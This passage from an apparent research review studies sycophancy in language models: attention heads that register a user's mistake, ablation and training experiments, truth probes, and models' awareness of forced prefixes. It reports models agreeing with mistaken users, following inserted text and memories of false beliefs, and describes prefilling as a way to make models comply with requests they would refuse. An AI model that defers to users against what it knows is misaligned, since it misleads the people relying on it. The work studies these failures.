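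When the study ranked heads by this influence, the user and neutral settings shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama overlap is more than chance, but a much smaller share than the 21 out of 32 in the original ranking. In Llama, at least, many of the heads that responded to errors in both settings were not among the most influential in both.

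Path patching changes only what one head passes to a particular later head or directly to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of patching 275 connections had a correlation of 0.993 between the two settings. Correlations were also above 0.97 when the study added prompts that told the model to lie. In Phi-4, a larger model from a different company, correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

These high correlations are good evidence that similar routes carry the effect in both settings, though a few very strong connections can produce a correlation this high even if many weak ones differ. The full analysis required too much computation for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the study measured only the direct connections from heads to the output.

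### What happens when the heads are silent?

In the best-known result, Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

Gemma's accuracy of 69 per cent should be compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, since the paired design has equal numbers of true and false statements. Gemma could score 69 per cent by reliably getting only 38 per cent of the statements right and performing at chance on the rest. The test could still detect some loss of ability, but it found none.

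Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50 per cent both before and after the heads were silenced, which is what it would get by answering "true" every time. Because the model started at chance, this result can't show that the intervention leaves factual judgement intact, though the paper counts it as evidence of that. Qwen2.5-32B provides better evidence because it started above chance, with accuracy of 68.5 per cent before and 67.5 per cent after.

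Silencing the shared heads left Gemma's accuracy at judging statements unchanged, though it should have fallen if those heads carried the model's judgement that a statement is false. Other heads may do the same job when nobody is applying pressure, or the shared heads may matter mainly for turning a judgement into a "no" to the user. Either explanation would fit the figures, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

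We also can't tell what changed in a model just from its agreeing more often with mistaken users. It may have become less resistant to errors, or it may have become more inclined to say yes in general, in which case it would also agree more with users who are right. Measuring how often it agrees with correct users would help to distinguish these explanations.

Silencing the shared heads lowered agreement with mistaken users by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but raised it in Gemma. In both models, the effect was much larger than that of silencing random heads with similar output weights. The shared heads therefore clearly matter, but they promote agreement in Qwen3-8B and help Gemma resist the user.

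In another test, Pandey silenced every attention head in Phi-4 and then restored just one of the shared heads. The model agreed with mistaken users 41 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent normally. A model with almost no working attention can hardly connect the user's answer to the question, so it probably agreed without judging the claim.

In very large models, the heads also seem less essential. Replacing the output of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with its average value had no reliable effect on agreement. However, removing a whole direction from the activations, the average difference between prompts with wrong and right beliefs, raised agreement by 10.5 points in the same model and from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B. A plausible reason the heads matter less is that large models carry the same information through many of them, so others make up for the missing ones.

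### Does the signal survive training against sycophancy?

Training can greatly change how often a model defers to users while leaving most of the shared heads in place. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are useful to compare because they share a base model and differ only in later training.

| Model | Agreement with mistaken users | Shared heads, out of 72 | Rise in agreement when the direction is removed |
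|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 57 | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | 51 | 27 points |

Agreement started lower in Llama-3.3, so it had more room to rise. But removing the direction also produced a larger share of the possible increase in Llama-3.3 (28 per cent) than in Llama-3.1 (17 per cent), so the newer model seems to depend more on the direction.

Pandey describes the training as masking the circuit without removing it, which makes the result sound more worrying than it need be. If the heads help a model recognise a user's mistake, we would want them to remain after training. The figures are consistent with a model that has learned to act on a signal it already had. In that case, removing the signal would make the model defer to users somewhat more again, just as hiding the evidence of an error would.

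Training can also make a model more sycophantic while barely changing the similarity between its two rankings of heads. This happened when other developers turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B, and sycophancy rose to 3.6 times its earlier level. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no chat training, the two rankings also shared 7 of their top 15 heads, so chat training is not the source of the overlap.

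Pandey then ran a more controlled experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The user was wrong in half of the 1,000 pairs and right in the rest, so a model could not do well by always disagreeing. A control used the same prompts but shuffled which reply counted as better.

Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's starting rate was 28 per cent in the silencing test, so these rates evidently depend a good deal on the test. To see whether the internal signal had changed, the study trained a probe to recognise when a user was wrong and tested it on true and false statements with no user.

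The probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random false statement higher than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The training lowered the AUROC only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. The models became less sycophantic, while a probe could still recognise false statements about as well as before.

Training did change how Mistral used the signal. Before training, removing the sycophancy direction slightly widened the model's margin between true and false statements. After training, removing it narrowed the margin by 18 per cent. This fits the idea that the training linked resistance to users more closely to factual judgement.

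### From a signal to knowledge

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Halawi and colleagues warn that reading the right answer from a model's activations is often a weak test, especially when the task is easy and the activations have thousands of dimensions. The logit lens is a stricter test because it finds only information in a form that the model's own output step can decode. Changing the activations and observing the reply tests even more directly whether the model uses the information.

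Pandey's experiments make such changes, so they show more than a probe alone would. But the signal may reflect preparation for a yes or no answer rather than a judgement about truth. The study measures it at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to answer. In Gemma, the direction for incorrect claims favours words such as "none" and "nothing", and its opposite favours words such as "yep" and "agreed". Heads that prepare a yes or a no would respond to errors in both settings, since the correct answer is "no" to a mistaken user and "false" to a false statement.

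That explanation works best for models that usually disagree with mistaken users. Gemma disagreed in 72 per cent of cases, so the average over its wrong-belief prompts mostly reflects those replies. Showing that a model registers an error but agrees anyway requires evidence from the replies in which it agreed.

The closest evidence that a model registers the right answer while giving the wrong one comes from Qwen3-8B. In one set of tests, it agreed with every mistaken user, so a probe trained on its activations to recognise those users was unlikely to be detecting a difference between planned "yes" and "no" replies. The probe also separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85, even though the model's own true-or-false answers were no better than chance.

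In the same study, Qwen therefore does well when knowledge is measured from its activations, which distinguish true from false statements, but fails when it is measured from its answers to users or its true-or-false replies. The model may have had no way to use the information, or the short answer format may have suited it badly. Asking it to answer the same trivia questions freely would help show which explanation is right.

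Even a reliable sign that the model registers an answer as false would not show that it has the right answer available. A model might register that "Sydney" fits badly with "capital of Australia" without being able to produce "Canberra". An experiment could test for the right answer by selecting questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then checking whether its activations still favour that answer when it agrees with the user.

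### Is there one signal for truth?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary facts mostly fail to recognise sycophantic answers. This suggests that sycophancy and other false statements mostly don't share a signal. The probes were trained on true and false statements about definitions, the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and those trained on one of these subjects generally worked well on the others.

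To test sycophancy, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie and compared it with a reply to the same question in which the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on facts did little better than guessing at distinguishing the two.

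| Model | AUROC before chat training | AUROC after chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on sycophantic replies separated them from honest ones almost perfectly, so the model's activations did differ between the two. The activations represented sycophantic replies differently from ordinary falsehoods, and chat training increased this difference. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than their base versions.

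The same study found that one probe trained on every kind of example worked well on all of them. The researchers conclude that signals for truth lie on a spectrum from general to specific to one subject. But the probe may simply be combining specific signals to produce the general one. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

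Pandey found better transfer in the other direction, from mistaken users to false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model. Size doesn't explain weak transfer well in general, because Gemma-2-2B scored much higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B despite being only slightly larger, and Ying and colleagues got 0.62 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

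Pandey explains the conflict by arguing that probes trained on all of a model's activations pick up features specific to one task, while the average difference between right and wrong prompts captures what the tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the probe behind the 0.83 as a standard classifier trained on the activations, which is the kind of probe that should have failed if this explanation were correct. The explanation may be partly right, but these results don't establish it.

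The two studies also measure different things. Pandey reads the activations at the end of the prompt, where the probe has to detect that the user's claim is wrong. Ying and colleagues read them while the model writes its reply, where the probe has to detect that the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could represent the user's statement as false without representing its own agreement in the same way. Running both kinds of probe at both positions, on the same prompts, would show how much of the conflict comes from this difference.

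### Errors in the model's own reply

In all the sycophancy experiments above, the user states the error. The false-example experiments put errors in a list before the question. A forced prefix puts the error in the model's own reply, and we can't assume that the same heads respond to it there, because Tsui's conversational-role direction shows that a model's activations depend on whose message contains the error and that this affects whether the model corrects it.

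Marín took layer-by-layer measurements with wrong answers placed after the question, but without the control needed to tell whether the model was judging the answer or simply conforming to the supplied word. Ying and colleagues instead probed replies that the model wrote itself, although the wrong answer still came from the user. The usual signal for factual truth was weak in those replies.

A direct test could adapt Pandey's method. For questions that a model answers correctly on its own, a tester would begin its reply with either "The capital of Australia is Sydney" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and rank the heads by how much their output differs between the two. If the shared heads still distinguished the two prefixes when the model left Sydney uncorrected, the model would be registering the error without acting on it. Silencing those heads when the model does correct itself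 would show whether its corrections depend on them.

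## How far do the results carry over to models in use?

Forced-prefix tests are a poor guide to how often models in use fail to correct mistakes they could fix. A model may react to a prefix partly because the text does not read like its own writing, and the mistakes testers plant differ from the ones models make. Some situations in use resemble the tests, but usually only in part.

### Can a model tell that the prefix is not its own?

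A model can pick up signs that it did not write a passage, even though its input doesn't record who wrote each token. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability prefill awareness. They measured it with 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games, none of which had a correct answer. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the other option.

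The researchers inserted text into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its reply, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked whether it had written all of its earlier text itself.

Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 reported inserted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was, and never reported its own text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never reported any text as inserted.

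These rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. The table shows Opus 4.5's results for text inserted into its reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages how often the model reports inserted text and how often it recognises its own, so a model that always says it wrote the text scores 50 per cent.

| Question put to the model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did you write every word of your earlier turns? | Lower than the standard question |
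| Standard question, which mentions prefill attacks and requires an immediate answer | 72% |
| The same, with an explanation of prefilling and a list of signs to look for | 86% |
| The standard question, with room to reason first | 96% |

The 96 per cent figure partly reflects the set-up. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers write into the model's real reasoning, so they put text in a visible block marked as thinking in its reply. Opus 4.5 seldom writes such a block for a casual question. When it detected the inserted text and gave a reason, it cited an odd structure 97 per cent of the time.

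When the model detected an inserted opening, the most common reasons it gave were an unfamiliar style (77 per cent of detected cases) and claims to experiences it does not have (57 per cent), such as enjoying chewy sweets. A model's explanation of its own answer may not give the real cause, but another experiment supports the role of style. When other models reworded the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, though Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect.

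"The capital of Australia is Sydney" offers few clues of this kind, because it is short and plain and the most unusual thing about it is that it is false.

### Does noticing the prefix explain the corrections?

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how often models detected inserted text and how often they resisted it. This is evidence against the idea that models correct a prefix because they recognise it as foreign. When the inserted text was the opening of its reply, Opus 4.5 reported it as foreign but still followed it in 28 per cent of cases. When the text was a complete earlier reply, the model went back to its own preference without reporting anything, also in 28 per cent of cases.

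Rewording the text in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it, but had no consistent effect on whether models resisted it. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. Some difference is inevitable, because there is little to resist in an argument for the option a model already prefers. The rewording result is therefore the better evidence that models were reacting to the content.

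Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference 17 to 45 percentage points more often when the system prompt warned that some of the assistant's text might be inserted. But the prompt also told the model not to be steered by text that wasn't its own, so some of the increase may come from following that instruction. An error-correction test without a warning probably measures mainly how a model reacts to the content of the prefix, though this conclusion rests on tests of preferences and may not hold for facts.

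The experiment also helps with a problem in Tsui's comparison, which both moved the error to the user's message and gave the model a new turn. Here, in some cases, the inserted text was in a complete assistant message, and the user then asked for one final answer. Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in about a third of these cases, compared with roughly one in eight when it continued from an inserted opening.

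This suggests that a new turn makes it easier for the model to reverse its answer, even when the text remains in the assistant's role. However, the user's request for a final answer also invited the model to reconsider, and the two kinds of inserted text differed in length.

In the 596 continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted text, it used a softer phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 63 per cent and a more abrupt one such as "wait" or "hold on" in only 5 per cent. In 40 per cent of them, it gave its own preference without acknowledging the inserted view. A count of correction markers that included "Wait" but not "actually" would therefore miss many of this model's reversals.

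### How models react to text they would not have written

A model's predictions can change after text it didn't write, even if it never reports that the text isn't its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain what comes next. They found that entropy was three to four times lower when chat models continued their own text than when they continued other text.

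Some of the comparisons changed the formatting and subject as well as the author. In a better-controlled comparison, five chat models each read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had no chat training, did not show it.

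Part of the explanation is surprise. After a model reads a token to which it had given a low probability, its predictions for the following tokens become less certain. G. and Lindsey found activations that track this surprise, and steering the model towards higher surprise raised the entropy of its predictions.

This gives a reason to expect planted and natural errors to behave differently. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.001 as the capital of Australia. If a tester writes Sydney anyway, its surprise is $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9. If the model wrongly gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and then picks it, the surprise is about 0.7. The planted error has the higher surprise, which may make it easier for the model to correct. That would fit what Wu and colleagues found, that models trained on planted errors recognised those errors more often than natural ones. But G. and Lindsey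 did not test wrong answers, and greater uncertainty could also make a continuation more erratic without making it more accurate.

They also asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether someone had written the start of its reply, known as a prefill. The model was given an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and a prefill such as "Haggis is". In five of the eight subjects tested, short prefills reliably led the model to report them, with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.99.

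The researchers then replaced the model's stored information about the open request with information from a request to describe haggis. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model was evidently comparing the opening with the answer it had planned when it read the request. This comparison did not depend on the activations that track surprise.

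For a factual question, such a comparison could make it hard to tell whether the model is reacting to an error or to text it didn't write. If the model would have named Canberra as Australia's capital, a prefix naming Sydney is both wrong and different from what it would have written. A tester could separate the two by using four prefixes, giving the right and the wrong answer in both the model's own style and another model's. If the model backtracked equally often from right and wrong answers in the other model's style, it would be reacting to the style.

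### Asking the model about the text afterwards

People also use forced prefixes to get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested whether ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters would disown such replies afterwards. They asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefix had changed whether the reply was safe, the models said they had meant it 27.3 per cent of the time on average.

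The models denied meaning 72.7 per cent of the prefilled replies, but they also said they had meant only 49.3 per cent of the replies they wrote without interference. Their denials therefore do not show that they recognised the prefilled replies as foreign. If half of all replies had a forced prefix, these averages imply that only 59 per cent of the replies a model denied meaning would be prefilled, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

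The results varied widely by model and by question, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-14B said it had meant about 87 per cent of its ordinary replies and 13 per cent of the prefilled ones, while models with 3 or 4 billion parameters said so about equally often for both kinds, or more often for the prefilled ones. But when asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B nearly always said no, whether or not the reply was prefilled. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, because a model can call a reply an accident and still identify it as its own.

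Much of what the models reported was a reaction to harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the internal signal associated with refusals, the difference between ordinary and prefilled replies shrank to nearly zero in all six models tested. Random changes to the weights also reduced the difference in some of the smaller models, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the difference was close to zero when the prefix was harmless text unrelated to the request, so we wouldn't expect those two models to disown a false statement about a capital city. The two Gemma models tested this way did show a difference with harmless prefixes.

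The researchers also trained models to answer the question about intention correctly. This usually widened the difference between ordinary and prefilled replies, but it did not improve the models' answers about tampering. Most models also became more likely to continue a harmful prefix. A model can therefore learn to disown text afterwards without learning to change course while writing it.

### How often do models miss errors they could have caught?

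Tsui also tested natural errors, which earlier Qwen and Llama models had made on their own and left uncorrected. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer when the same error appeared in a user's message.

| Collection and subject | Model | Errors | Right answer when the user states the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, mathematics | Qwen2-7B | 198 | 6.1% |
| ProcessBench, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 172 | 6.4% |
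| ProcessBench, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 274 | 9.9% |
| RewardBench 2, facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 5.3% |
| RewardBench 2, facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 130 | 10.8% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 138 | 4.3% |

The 5.3 per cent rate for Qwen2.5-7B is based on only about four factual errors, and its margin of error is almost as large as the rate. On ProcessBench, leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised the rates to between 10.5 and 12.5 per cent, as we would expect if many of the other errors were beyond the models' ability.

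Tsui treats the range of 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model that gives the right answer when a user states the error was able to produce that answer. In some of the remaining 90 per cent or so of cases, the model may also have had the knowledge but deferred to the user or been misled by the wrong solution.

The lower bound depends on a generous standard for "able", because the new turn gives the model a second attempt, and a model that solves the problem only one time in ten could count as able by succeeding on it. Asking each question again without the wrong answer would show how much of the 4.3 to 10.8 per cent comes from the second attempt.

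These figures also can't be set directly against the 64.5 per cent blind spot for injected errors. The blind spot compares two correction rates on questions that models can often answer, while the natural-error figure starts from mistakes that a model has already left in place. To estimate how often a user receives a mistake that the model could have fixed, we would need three quantities:

$$P(\text{fixable mistake left in}) = P(E)\times P(F\mid E)\times P(U\mid E,F)$$

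Here $E$ means that the model makes an error, $F$ that it can fix the error, and $U$ that it leaves the error uncorrected. Suppose a model makes an error in 5 per cent of its replies, could fix 20 per cent of those errors, and leaves 80 per cent of the fixable ones uncorrected (invented figures). Users would then receive a fixable error in 0.8 per cent of replies.

The blind spot is evidence about the last factor only, and only for planted errors. It doesn't measure how often models make errors or how many they could fix. The 64.5 per cent figure also comes partly from sums such as 1 + 1, which the tested models would seldom get wrong on their own, so it is not a rate for models in use.

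### Which models can outsiders test?

Access to prefilling limits who can check these results on other models. Wang and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, to test 75 combinations of model and provider, covering models from 14 developers. They gave each combination three unfinished replies, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and only 23 of the 75 continued all three.

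Before any forced-prefix test, it is worth checking that the model continues the prefilled text. Some software accepts a prefilled message but lets the model start a new reply after it. If the prefix is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the model starts a new reply with Canberra, it can seem to have corrected itself when it has only ignored the prefix. Support for prefilling can also depend on the provider, so another researcher may need more than the model's name to repeat a test.

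Wang and colleagues counted 22 usable models but kept only eight, because they needed each model to have a stable preference on at least 327 questions. A test of known facts would not require stable preferences, so it could probably include more of the 22.

Some models, including Claude models since version 4.6, reject unfinished replies. Testers can still edit a complete earlier reply and add a new user message. Wang and colleagues used such edited or replaced conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. This method shows how a model treats an earlier mistake in a conversation, but not whether it would stop and correct itself halfway through a reply. Developers can presumably still run the original test on their own models, but outsiders have to rely on what they publish.

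### Situations in use that resemble the test

Forced prefixes are unusual in chat, but models in use also receive text that contains earlier mistakes. How closely a test matches real use depends on who made the mistake and where it appears in the model's input.

| Situation | Who made the mistake | Where the model meets it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier wrong answer in a long conversation | The same model | A complete earlier reply | An edited earlier reply |
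| A small model's opening | Another model | The start of the current reply | A forced prefix |
| A stored memory of a user's mistake | The user | Background text in the prompt | A user-stated error or false premise |
| A change of model during a conversation | An older model | Complete earlier replies | Continuing another model's conversation |

In a long conversation, the model has a new turn in which to correct its earlier mistake, which may help. But the model made this mistake itself, so it may assign it a higher probability than a planted error and may still get the fact wrong. A later question may also depend on the mistake without asking about it directly. If a model has answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the user then asks how to get from the capital to Melbourne, the model has to correct an answer that the user hasn't questioned.

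The closest match is a system that starts a reply with one model and finishes it with another. In Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, a tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch writes the first four to eight words and a much larger model in the cloud continues. The user can start reading at once, so the opening hides the delay before the larger model responds. Because the words are already on the screen, the larger model cannot delete them. (In speculative decoding, another way of pairing a small model with a large one, the large model checks the words before the user sees them.)

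The larger model had to correct the opening in 3.7 to 8.4 per cent of queries. These figures don't include cases where it accepted a wrong opening without comment. The set-up also differs from a standard forced-prefix test. Rather than rely on the larger model to recover unprompted, the researchers told it that it was continuing an opening and how to recover if the opening was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways for a model to recover from a mistake: correcting it openly, moving naturally towards the right answer, or turning it into a joke. The 15 people in their user study strongly preferred the natural and humorous versions. That preference makes sense for small talk but could be a problem for facts, because a reader who sees "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and then a smooth change of subject may never learn that the statement was wrong.

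### Mistakes that return from memory

Some AI agents store information from past conversations and add it to later prompts. If a user says something false, the agent may retrieve it when the user later asks a neutral question about the same subject. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user tells the agent they learned at school that the Great Wall can be seen from space, and later asks whether it can.

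In a preliminary experiment, three models answered factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. All three were less accurate with the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed the most, with accuracy falling from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent. The share of its answers that followed the misleading clue rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

The second change is 12 percentage points larger than the first (28 against 16). So in about 12 per cent of cases, on balance, the memory seems to have replaced one wrong answer with another. The model was already wrong on 44 per cent of the questions without any memory, so the experiment covers more than facts it knew. The fall in accuracy is still good evidence that false memories made the model get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

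The same happened when the misleading information was part of a full past conversation. On factual questions from the main benchmark, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49.1 per cent without memory to 30.6 per cent with the whole conversation in its prompt.

A stored memory is more like a user-stated error than an error in the model's own reply, and in-context updating is a natural explanation for its influence. The memory is weak evidence, since it shows only what the user once believed. But it can affect many later answers, because the agent may retrieve it in each new session. Xiang and colleagues point out that agents also need memories to give personal advice, so ignoring them all would be a poor solution. The agent has to recognise that a user's belief about the Great Wall is relevant to the conversation but does not settle the factual question.

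### Tests that continue another model's conversation

Evaluators sometimes give a new model a conversation in which the assistant has already behaved badly and check whether the model continues the behavior. This can show how a model acts in situations that would rarely arise naturally. The same design works for testing factual sycophancy. A tester could take a conversation in which an older model agreed with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and see whether the new model withdraws the claim.

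Prefill awareness, a model's recognition that it did not write the text attributed to it, can distort the results of such tests. Wang and colleagues asked models about transcripts in which earlier assistant messages described seriously harmful actions. In 88 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said the messages were not its own. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of the model's own misconduct, so they could not tell whether it recognised another author or was rejecting the bad behaviour. In either case, a model that refuses to continue someone else's misconduct might still continue its own.

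Results from harmless transcripts were inconsistent. Opus 4.5 recognised its own work fairly well in coding tasks but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all coding transcripts, including most of its own successes.

A fault in the testing software also affected the results. It added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written those messages. Removing the tags changed the detection rates substantially.

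A more controlled experiment used 2,772 items based on existing conversations, in which another source had rewritten some of the assistant's turns. When asked directly, several of the 14 models could tell original turns from replacements better than chance. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the models almost never mentioned the replaced turns when they were only asked to continue, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

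A model that doesn't mention a prefix might therefore still recognise, if asked, that it didn't write the text. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately. In a sycophancy test, that would mean recording whether the new model corrects the false claim, then asking in a separate follow-up whether it wrote the earlier replies. Running the same test on conversations in which the new model itself had agreed with a user's false claim would show whether it treats its own mistakes the same way.
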